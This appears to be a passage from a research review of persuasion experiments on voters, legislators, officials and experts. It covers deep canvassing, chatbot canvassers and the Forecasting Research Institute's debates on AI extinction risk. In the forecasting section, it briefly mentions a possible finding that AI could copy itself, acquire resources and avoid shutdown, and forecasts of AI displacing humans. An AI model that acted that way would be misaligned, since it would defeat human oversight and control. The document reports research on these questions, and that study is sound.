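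Whether the effects are uniform depends on how much variation counts as large. The researchers estimated that the true effect on vote choice varies between advertisements with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If so, most advertisements would fall between −3.3 and 4.7 points, and one near the top of that range would be very valuable to a campaign. However, the statistical test did not firmly establish that the effects vary at all. The researchers' *Errata* give 0.43 points on the five-point scale as the largest favourable estimate in any week, but with only 1,000 or 2,000 people a week, chance alone could produce a few estimates that large. Hewitt, Coppock and colleagues (2024) had more data, from all 146 experiments that campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences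 between advertisements, so choosing the best one should help a campaign somewhat.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and measured their effect using precinct vote counts rather than surveys. The effect on the Democratic share of the vote was small and fairly precisely estimated. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that even experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve, because they isolate one message from everything else happening in an election or take place when voters' party identities are not fully active.

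*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Loyalty or too little new information

One explanation for these small effects is that voters stay loyal to their party whatever they learn. Another is that by the autumn of an election year, voters already know most of what a campaign tells them. In that case, Bayesian updating would produce small effects even without party loyalty.

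*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tests these explanations against each other in four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, with 113,742 people and 291 messages. According to the abstract published by Democracy Chronicles, messages with more information persuaded people more, though the amount of information shouldn't matter much if loyalty were the only explanation. People also moved more when they learned about the candidate they knew less about, and some partisans switched to the other side's candidate.

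These findings support the informational account without ruling out loyalty, since both could limit persuasion at once. If voters resist mostly because they have already heard the arguments, the near-zero average in the field trials reflects a limit on familiar messages about familiar candidates, and new information could have a larger effect. Oregon's voters, who learned something new about their senator, fit this account. Neither Kalla and Broockman nor Coppock and colleagues found that independents were easier to persuade, which also fits, because independents have seen the same news as everyone else. However, those subgroup comparisons are fairly imprecise.

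### Deep canvassing

The main evidence against a low limit comes from deep canvassing, a method that activists at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed. Canvassers talk with people at their doors, asking about their lives and listening without judging them, instead of mainly presenting arguments.

Michael LaCour and Donald Green published a study in *Science* of the Center's canvassing on same-sex marriage, and gay rights groups around the world took it as a template. Broockman and Kalla then exposed problems with the study, as Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts. *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May 2015, which removed the evidence for the method but did not show that the method fails. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, LaCour denied the accusations but said he could not prove his case because the original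 data had been destroyed.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested it themselves in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and activists feared a backlash. A canvasser knocked unannounced, asked for the voter by name, and explained that the voter might have to decide whether to repeal the law. The canvasser asked what the voter thought and why, then showed a video with arguments on both sides. Next, the canvasser asked the voter to describe a time when other people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see in that experience something of what transgender people go through. The researchers thought this part mattered most. At the end of the conversation, which took about ten minutes, the voter said whether and how it had changed their mind.

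The researchers followed 501 voters who came to the door. Some had this conversation, and others had one about recycling. The researchers surveyed both groups after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, hiding the topic among dozens of other questions. The conversation made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0–100 scale. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversation affected Democrats, Republicans and people who had begun with below-average acceptance, and there was an effect in every follow-up survey.

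The groups reported similar support for the law itself in the first two surveys. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, and before the six-week survey they registered a plan to define the word in the question. With the definition, people who had discussed the issue were more supportive by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Everyone then watched a real attack advertisement against similar laws. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained. By three months the advertisement's effect had gone, and the gap was 0.30 points. Two of these three results used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass than two-tailed tests, so the evidence on the law is weaker than the evidence on prejudice.

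*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reported three larger trials with 230 canvassers in seven places. The effects below combine questions on prejudice and policy, average over all follow-up surveys, and include people who answered the door or phone but soon ended the conversation.

| Trial | People reached, all groups | Last follow-up | Effect (SD) |
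|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 501 | 3 months | 0.16 |
| Unauthorised immigrants, with personal stories | 2,374 (with the row below) | 3–6 months | 0.08 |
| Unauthorised immigrants, arguments only | — | 3–6 months | 0.02 |
| Transgender people, stories and video | 1,858 (with the row below) | 1 month | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, video story only | — | 1 month | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 1 month | 0.04 |

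The immigration trial ran from August to October 2018 in Tennessee and two Californian counties, in areas where the organisers expected many people to be hostile to unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers asked people to recall a time someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it, and told stories about immigrants they knew or about themselves. They also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. A second group of voters heard the corrections and arguments but did not exchange stories with the canvassers.

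Support for welcoming policies among people who received the full version was 0.11 SD higher than in the control group after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant. The full version added stories, but it also lasted longer (11 minutes against 5). The extra time alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because in the 2016 transgender trial a 7.7-minute version did as well as a 10.5-minute one, although that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

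The shorter version in that trial used only a video story about a transgender woman. Canvassers neither told their own stories nor asked for the voter's, and the effect was still 0.08 SD. This counts against the original idea that people have to connect the issue to their own experience. A later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), credits "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the group.

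The later effects were also at most half the size of Miami's. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a smaller effect in the 2016 trials because the new organisations had less experience with long conversations. Their explanation is plausible, but small early studies that find an effect often overestimate it, and the Miami study had only 501 people. The larger trials are the better guide to what an ordinary organisation could achieve.

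The number of opponents who changed sides is less clear. In the immigration trial, the average share of welcoming policies that people *strongly* supported rose from 29% to 33%, while the share they supported at all rose by 2.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Part of the movement therefore probably came from mild supporters becoming firm ones. The effect persisted among Republicans, and immigration was a contentious issue in a campaign year, but no one sorted voters by how certain they were of their views or how important the issue was to them.

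### The same conversation with a chatbot

Deep canvassing is slow and costly, so several groups have tried using AI in place of human canvassers. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to talk about transgender rights with OpenAI's GPT-4o or to have no conversation. Participants first answered a questionnaire about which moral values, such as fairness, loyalty or purity, mattered most to them. The researchers told the model to frame its case in terms of those values and to follow the stages of a deep canvass over about six exchanges.

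Immediately afterwards, people in the chatbot group were 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on the 0–100 scale, depending on the statistical adjustments. Their agreement with statements on transgender rights was about 0.1 SD higher, and their willingness to sign a petition or take similar action was 0.23 to 0.28 SD higher. A week later, most of the adjusted estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero.

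The researchers conclude that the effects faded, but the results differ across the three measures. In their most heavily adjusted model, the effect on willingness to act fell clearly, from 0.23 to 0.04 SD, and the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. The effect on attitudes hardly changed, at 0.088 SD immediately afterwards and 0.087 a week later. It lost statistical significance because more than half the participants didn't return, which left 1,155 people and an interval from −0.02 to 0.20. That interval is consistent with the effect on attitudes either fading completely or persisting in full.

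In the first survey, about 12% of the chatbot group dropped out before finishing, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were the ones who disliked the conversation, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was. When the researchers made worst-case assumptions about the missing people, only the effect on willingness to act stayed clearly above zero.

The model only partly succeeded in matching its arguments to people's values. In about nine in ten conversations, it relied most on fairness, regardless of what the person had said mattered to them. People warmed more when the arguments happened to match their values more closely, but the researchers did not randomise the match, and after a week it no longer predicted how much people warmed. People who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority changed their attitudes less.

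Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a better comparison in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, giving the control group an AI conversation about smartphones with the same structure. Among 1,108 Americans, the conversation about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD immediately afterwards. Human canvassers achieved a smaller reduction, 0.07 SD, but theirs was measured after a week, and the AI's advantage could easily disappear within days. The doorstep trials never measured the immediate effect, so their figures leave out any effect that had faded by the first follow-up, and nobody can calculate how much of the initial effect lasted.

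### Why prejudice moved and votes did not

Broockman and Kalla ran both the trials where canvassing failed and those where it worked, using much the same design, so differences in method between research teams can't explain the gap in results. Chance can't easily explain it either, because the upper end of the confidence interval for late campaign canvassing in 2016 was about 0.03 SD, well below the 0.08 SD effect of the immigration conversations.

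Party labels partly explain when contact with voters changes their votes. In the earlier studies that Kalla and Broockman pooled, contact changed votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where no party label separates the options. Most of those contests were competitive, so competition alone doesn't prevent persuasion. In North Carolina, canvassers ended their visits by leaving leaflets about the race for governor and a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The leaflets shifted support by 0.07 standard deviations in the governor's race and 0.18 in the court race. The difference could be chance, and people may have had the leaflet in front of them as they answered the survey, but a larger effect in the nonpartisan race is what we would expect if party labels limit persuasion.

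But the canvassing effects lasted even though immigration was also a partisan issue in 2018 and President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants at the time. The effects in the transgender trials also survived an opposing advertisement, so opposing messages don't erase all persuasion. They may have more effect on preferences between two candidates, because voters have to choose by election day and can follow their party. Someone can feel warmer towards immigrants for months and still vote for a candidate who wants to deport them.

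The style of conversation also matters, at least for prejudice. Voters who heard only arguments about immigration responded about as little as voters who heard a campaign's case for its candidate. The successful trials differed from the failed ones both in what canvassers were trying to change and in how they talked, so either difference could explain the results. A trial that used personal stories to support a candidate in the last weeks of a general election would separate the two explanations. The near-zero average would be a limit on a style of campaigning if the trial worked, and a limit on changing partisan vote choice itself if it failed.

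Far fewer people hear these conversations than canvassers set out to reach. For the immigration trial, the researchers invited 217,600 registered voters to the first survey, and 7,870 took part. Canvassers later found 2,374 (30%) of them at home. Kalla and Broockman call their 0.08 SD an intent-to-treat effect, but it covers only people who came to the door. If the rest were unaffected, the average across everyone assigned to a visit would be about 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 SD. The people who answered the follow-up surveys were also somewhat older, whiter and more politically active than registered voters overall. Reweighting to correct for this typically made the effects slightly larger, but it can't correct for differences that voter records don't show, such as how willing someone is to talk to a stranger about immigration.

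## Field experiments on legislators, officials and policy professionals

Elected officials and policy professionals hear arguments as part of their job, and many have a public record to defend, so they might be harder to persuade than ordinary voters. Experiments on them are scarce, but researchers can often record what an official did, such as backing a bill or adopting a policy, instead of relying on survey answers. These actions don't measure belief directly, because a legislator may agree with an argument and stay quiet, or may back a bill he has doubts about as a favour to a colleague.

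### Briefings from a caucus staffer

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes a trial with 76 of the 99 members of a Southern US state's lower house, using 16 bills to help military veterans. He randomly picked four bills for each member, and a staffer then met the member to explain what problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. The staffer worked for the veterans' caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, and told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Every member agreed to a meeting.

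Members cosponsored (publicly put their names to) 13.5% of the bills the staffer had explained to them and 8.1% of the rest. After adjusting for differences between bills and between members, Zelizer estimated a gain of 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. He infers that many members had held back because they knew too little about the bills. That seems plausible in this legislature, because it had no committee on veterans' affairs and none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists there represented veterans.

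The staffer's briefings on one bill pointed out a serious drafting error. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but about 76% of the members who had heard about it voted for the bill, compared with 93% of the others. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, and the difference was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test. Still, it suggests that members responded to what the staffer told them and not merely to the attention.

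The briefings worked mainly on members already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often a member cosponsored other bills from the same sponsor. For members with an average record of supporting the sponsor, a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1% to 10.7%, but it made little difference to members who had rarely supported the sponsor. The pattern was statistically clear only when he measured inclination using bills from the same session, and the briefings might have influenced cosponsorship of those bills too.

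Persuading one legislator can also influence others. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues from two field experiments that legislators take cues from colleagues. A trial that compares individuals can miss part of this influence because it also spreads to the comparison group. In the veterans trial, accounting for this spread did not change his conclusion about the briefings.

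### The same briefing from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four trials with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect on legislators' public positions.

The first trial took place in the same Southern legislature a year after the staff briefings, again with 16 veterans' bills. This time a citizen advocate briefed some members, and the caucus staffer gave the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members. He met 22 of the 24 members the researchers assigned to him. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

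| Who gave the briefing | Bills cosponsored | Adjusted effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | — | — |
| Citizen advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Caucus staffer | 26.7% | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |

The staffer's raw lead of 10.4 points is misleading because, by chance, he briefed members unusually often on two bills that were popular anyway. The adjusted figure compares briefed and unbriefed members on the same bill. This removes more than half of the lead, and the rest could be due to chance.

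Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the lobbyist. This trial alone is too small to establish that. The two adjusted effects differ by 5.2 points, with an interval from about −2 to 12.5 if we treat them as independent. The staffer's success the year before makes the conclusion more believable, but the trial compared one staffer with one lobbyist, so the difference could come from their personal skills rather than their jobs. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says he held the caucus's meetings with about 75 legislators himself. Camp and colleagues describe using the same staffer, so the more successful messenger in their trial was apparently one of the researchers.

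The other three trials took place in a Northern legislature with well-paid, full-time members. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for student aid and for building grants to colleges. Each legislator also received a one-page research report for one of the two programmes, chosen at random. In the first year, 3 of 210 legislators tweeted support for the programme with the report, and 6 for the one without. A year later, the figures were 5 and 7 of 206. In the last trial, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email 100 others, and nobody in either group tweeted.

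With so few tweets, these trials are a poor test of what legislators believed. A legislator could have found the report convincing but seen no reason to tweet about it. Still, the results from the first two years are precise enough to rule out gains in public support of more than about 2.5 points. In a 2022 trial by Grose and colleagues, which Camp and colleagues cite, lobbying raised legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points. The lobbyists approached legislators' staff, and the lobbying worked only when they took the staff to dinner, not when they met them in the capitol.

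Camp and colleagues offer several explanations for their results. The bills were nearly final, and lobbyists may have more influence while legislators are still drafting them. Legislators also hear from party leaders, donors, journalists and constituents, and these influences cannot all have large, independent effects on the same decision. Statisticians call this the piranha problem, and it is a reason to expect a low ceiling on the average effect of any single contact, even if some contacts matter a lot.

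Camp and colleagues emphasise credibility as the explanation, since a lobbyist has an obvious stake in the outcome. Distrust of the source also weakens AI persuasion, at least among the general public. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a US survey experiment in which researchers warned some people about political bias in chatbots before a short conversation with ChatGPT. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), so most of the effect remained. Trials of AI persuaders on sitting legislators or officials are hard to find, and it's unclear whether an official would treat a chatbot more like a lobbyist or a caucus staffer.

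### Whether officials look at all

The advocate met nearly everyone on his list and still had no detectable effect, but many messages to officials go unread. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard showing their constituents' opinions, which surveys had found legislators often misjudge. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11% opened the dashboard in one study and 2.3% in another. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

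Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. The low uptake is striking, though busy people ignore many emails without objecting to their contents. The accuracy result is weaker evidence of resistance because so few legislators looked at the dashboard. If the dashboard made its users 10 points more accurate, the average across everyone invited would rise by only 1.1 points in the first study and 0.2 in the second, which would be very hard to detect.

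A trial in New Mexico was more encouraging. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's proposals for a special summer session and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. The survey covered proposals that were about to come up, while Kalla and Porter's dashboard used a national survey from 2016, and this may help explain why the results differed. But legislators may follow local opinion without changing their own views of a policy.

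### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, one on local officials' beliefs and another on mayors' actions, conducted with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that includes most of the country's local governments.

The experiment on beliefs surveyed 764 officials, about half of them mayors, at the confederation's conferences. They estimated how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid lottery tickets to see what one randomised trial of such a programme had found. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36. Most received the result for free whatever they bid, so the researchers could also measure its effect on less keen officials.

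Their new estimates were close to a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study's result

Here w is the weight an official gives the study, which averaged about one third. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 SD and then saw a study reporting 0.1 SD would typically lower their estimate to 0.3 SD. Officials gave the next study they saw 30% less weight, as Bayesian updating predicts if the first study had made them more certain.

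Hjort and colleagues also tested whether officials paid enough attention to sample size. If sample size alone determines how informative a study is, a Bayesian's ratio w ÷ (1 − w) should rise in proportion to sample size. A study across the United States had 38 times as many participants as one in Michigan, but the officials' ratio was only 5.4 times as high. The researchers interpret this as underreaction to sample size. A more charitable explanation is that even a very large American study leaves doubt about whether the programme would work in a Brazilian town, which limits how much weight any foreign study deserves.

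The officials showed no overall tendency to favour results that confirmed their expectations or made the programme look good, but individuals varied a lot. About 28% did not change their estimate at all, and 15% moved away from the study's result. Those who did not change their estimate may have had very firm beliefs, but almost all the officials had been willing to pay something for the findings, which would be odd if they expected to learn nothing. Rounding explains some of the unchanged estimates, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1 SD. Someone whose estimate moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would have given 0.5 both times.

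The experiment on behaviour took place at the confederation's 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained the research on such letters, including the finding that they increased compliance by about 12%. Of the mayors invited, 37.9% came, a far larger share than opened Kalla and Porter's dashboard. The mayors were already at the convention and trusted the host, and in earlier interviews mayors had said that they wanted more tax revenue.

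Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Among mayors who came because of the invitation, the session made their municipality 10.3 percentage points more likely to send reminders, from a base of 31.7%. The confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Across all invited mayors, the average increase was about 4 points (10.3 × 0.38).

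This follow-up was much longer than in any of the canvassing trials, but a policy can outlast the belief that led to it, because a tax office with a template and a mailing list can keep sending letters after the mayor has forgotten the session. The survey did find some lasting change in beliefs. In the control group, mayors and tax officials misestimated the letters' effect by about 7 points on average, and the session reduced that error by 1.4 points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well.

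The letters were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. The session, like the mailing about abortion rights in Oregon, gave people information on how to get something they already wanted. Its success therefore shows little about whether research could change the mind of a mayor who had campaigned against a policy.

### Op-eds for policy professionals

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, directly compared elites with the general public, though in a survey experiment rather than a field trial. They emailed 32,498 people whom they considered political or policy professionals, including journalists, congressional staff, law professors and bankers. About 7% took part. The researchers showed some participants a real newspaper op-ed arguing for a libertarian position, then asked all participants about the policies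 concerned. They ran the same experiment with 3,571 members of the public, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

| Subject of the op-ed | Effect on the public (SD) | Effect on professionals (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for railways through user fees | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A flat income tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Vouchers for veterans' health care | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| The benefits of Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |
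| Average | 0.58 | 0.28 |

*Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the public's average as 0.52 SD, but that average includes a fifth op-ed, on climate change, that the professionals did not see. On the four op-eds that both groups saw, the professionals moved about half as far as the public. When the researchers split the scale at the public's midpoint, the average op-ed raised agreement with its author by 12 percentage points among professionals and 20 among the public.

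Zaller's model would predict this for people who already know many arguments about a policy. Two simpler explanations, that the professionals had less room to move on the scale and that they skimmed the op-eds, fit less well. Without the op-eds, the two groups' average answers to the main questions differed by at most 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The professionals did spend less time than the public on three of the op-eds, but according to the corrected figures, they spent about 31 seconds longer on the one about veterans, and it moved them far less than it moved the public.

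The Wall Street op-ed had almost as large an effect on policy professionals as on the public, so professionals are not uniformly resistant to persuasion. On most issues, Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference between the effects on Republicans and Democrats in either group. But averaged across the op-eds, Republicans in the public sample moved by 0.88 points on the seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.58. This difference is evidence against the strong form of Coppock's claim that everyone moves by the same amount.

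After ten days, about half of the effect remained in both groups. The researchers surveyed the public again at 30 days and found little further loss. They suggest that an op-ed both teaches readers something and brings certain considerations to mind, and that only the second effect fades quickly. They did not survey the professionals beyond day ten, so the effect may not have levelled off in that group.

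The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, funded all payments to participants, employed two of the three researchers and had published work by most of the op-ed writers. It agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found. A larger concern is that the professionals who answered an unpaid political survey may be more open to new arguments than the 93% who did not.

### How strongly officials held these beliefs

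Most of these trials did not test strongly held beliefs. Only one of the 16 veterans' bills in Zelizer's study received any votes against it, so members who had not cosponsored a bill were probably more often undecided or unaware of it than opposed to it. Few politicians campaign against student aid either. Hjort and colleagues did not ask officials how certain they were of their estimates. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on a subject like Obamacare.

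He came closer to testing partisan resistance in another trial, where members of a caucus discussed bills together. Legislators usually gave less support to bills from the other party, even when the sponsor's voting record suggested similar views. Discussion increased support most among members of the party opposing the sponsor's and nearly eliminated this gap. But a member who backs a colleague's bill after discussing it hasn't necessarily changed a firm belief. The lower support may partly reflect uncertainty about what the other party is proposing, which is easier to remove than disagreement.

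*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 534 state legislators on attitudes more closely tied to party identity. The legislators greatly overestimated how hostile the other party's voters were and how much those voters supported undemocratic practices and political violence. Giving a random group of the legislators accurate figures significantly reduced their own support for undemocratic practices, but the reduction in their hostility towards the other party was only marginally significant.

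This correction may have changed attitudes where many others have not because it addressed one of the reasons legislators held those attitudes. Someone who thinks the other side is about to break the rules may want to break them first. The legislators also started out less supportive of undemocratic practices than the general public. The correction gave them another reason for a position most of them probably already preferred, so it was easier to accept than an argument against their own party's programme.

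The samples also left out many of the most powerful people. Zelizer excluded party leaders from the briefing trial, and Camp and colleagues excluded some leaders from their Northern trials because the lobbyist could not risk leaving them in the control group. The Southern legislature had part-time members and few staff, and the Brazilian mayors in the tax experiment governed towns averaging about 21,000 people. A national minister with expert advisers might learn less from a briefing or never see it. Most participants also received only a briefing, a short session or an article, which is much less exposure than an economics course for judges or a long debate between forecasters.

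## Experts who tried to change each other's minds

The Brazilian mayors in the tax experiment heard only 45 minutes of evidence. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, paid experts and skilled forecasters to argue for weeks or months about threats to humanity, including AI. If persuasion simply grew with exposure to arguments, the two sides should have ended up much closer together.

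### The 2022 tournament

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, mostly on political and economic questions up to two years ahead. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

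Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interview the Institute's research director about the four stages of the forecasting exercise. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

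Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. The Institute also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It could not sensibly promise a bonus in 2100, so on the long-run questions it paid participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. It asked separately for participants' own long-run beliefs and offered no payment for those answers.

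| Median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | First stage | End |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' probability estimates roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points. It shrank less in relative terms, with the experts' estimate going from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. Both groups became less worried, which moved the superforecasters further from the experts' original view, but the experts' estimate fell by more. Karger says that persuasion may have moved the experts, or that news of growing attention to AI safety may have reassured them.

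About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so the 6% and the 3% may partly describe different people. Participants also complained in the comments about slow replies and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others childish. In one kind of deadlock, an expert relied on a risk estimate from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Poor engagement can't fully explain why so few people changed their minds, because the Institute found that few did even among the most active participants.

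### The 2023 collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Institute then ran a smaller project with closer contact between participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning that opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

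The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31. Before the debates, the Institute asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the dispute.

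Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast just to correct a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the group's total fall. Of the other three, one had learned more about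 how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought an AI takeover without a catastrophe more likely, and one gave no reason. Argument between the groups may therefore have caused very little of the modest convergence.

The sceptics also received far more of the other side's case than the concerned group did, and their median hardly changed.

### What they disagreed about

Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and summarising an argument requires only a fairly basic understanding of it.

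The dispute also did not come down to events expected soon. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers should change people's forecasts for 2100. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. She would drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues rate a crux like this at 5–10% of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For at least half the participants in each group, the best crux was about that informative or better.

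One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5. According to Karger, the sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

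The groups differed more about the long run. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

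The two sides also reasoned from different comparisons. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

### How much the result can tell us

These projects tested persuasion by argument under unusually favorable conditions. The participants were capable and well informed, they were paid to engage, and in the second project they spent more time on the subject than any voter or legislator in the field trials spent with a canvasser or lobbyist.

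They are much weaker as experiments on persuasion. Neither had a control group, so nobody knows how far the news alone would have changed participants' minds. The second had only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and any superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to go above 1% could not have joined the sceptics. Its participants were asked to find cruxes rather than to persuade each other. No one measured how certain participants were or how important the issue was to them. Many said forecasts this far ahead deserve little confidence, so they may have held their views loosely and still seen no reason to change them.

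Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. The Institute asked members of the public about AI-caused extinction by 2100 and got a median of 2%. It then showed the same people the chances of various rare events, and their median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. In follow-up work, several people picked the lowest figure on the list. Karger had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are probably less easily swayed. Even so, a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% is too small to interpret as persuasion.

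### Stubbornness, priors or familiar arguments

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the tournament result hard to reconcile with careful Bayesian updating. They think a better explanation is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because they wouldn't soon face the embarrassment of being wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

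That evidence fits both stubbornness and an honest disagreement about the long run. As Karger says in the interview, a flat line and the start of an exponential curve look much the same, so people who expect very different futures can agree about the next few years. The worried experts overestimated other people's concern, which suggests that they mostly talked to each other. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant admitted afterwards that he had mostly forgotten that smart people still considered recent AI advances hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them.

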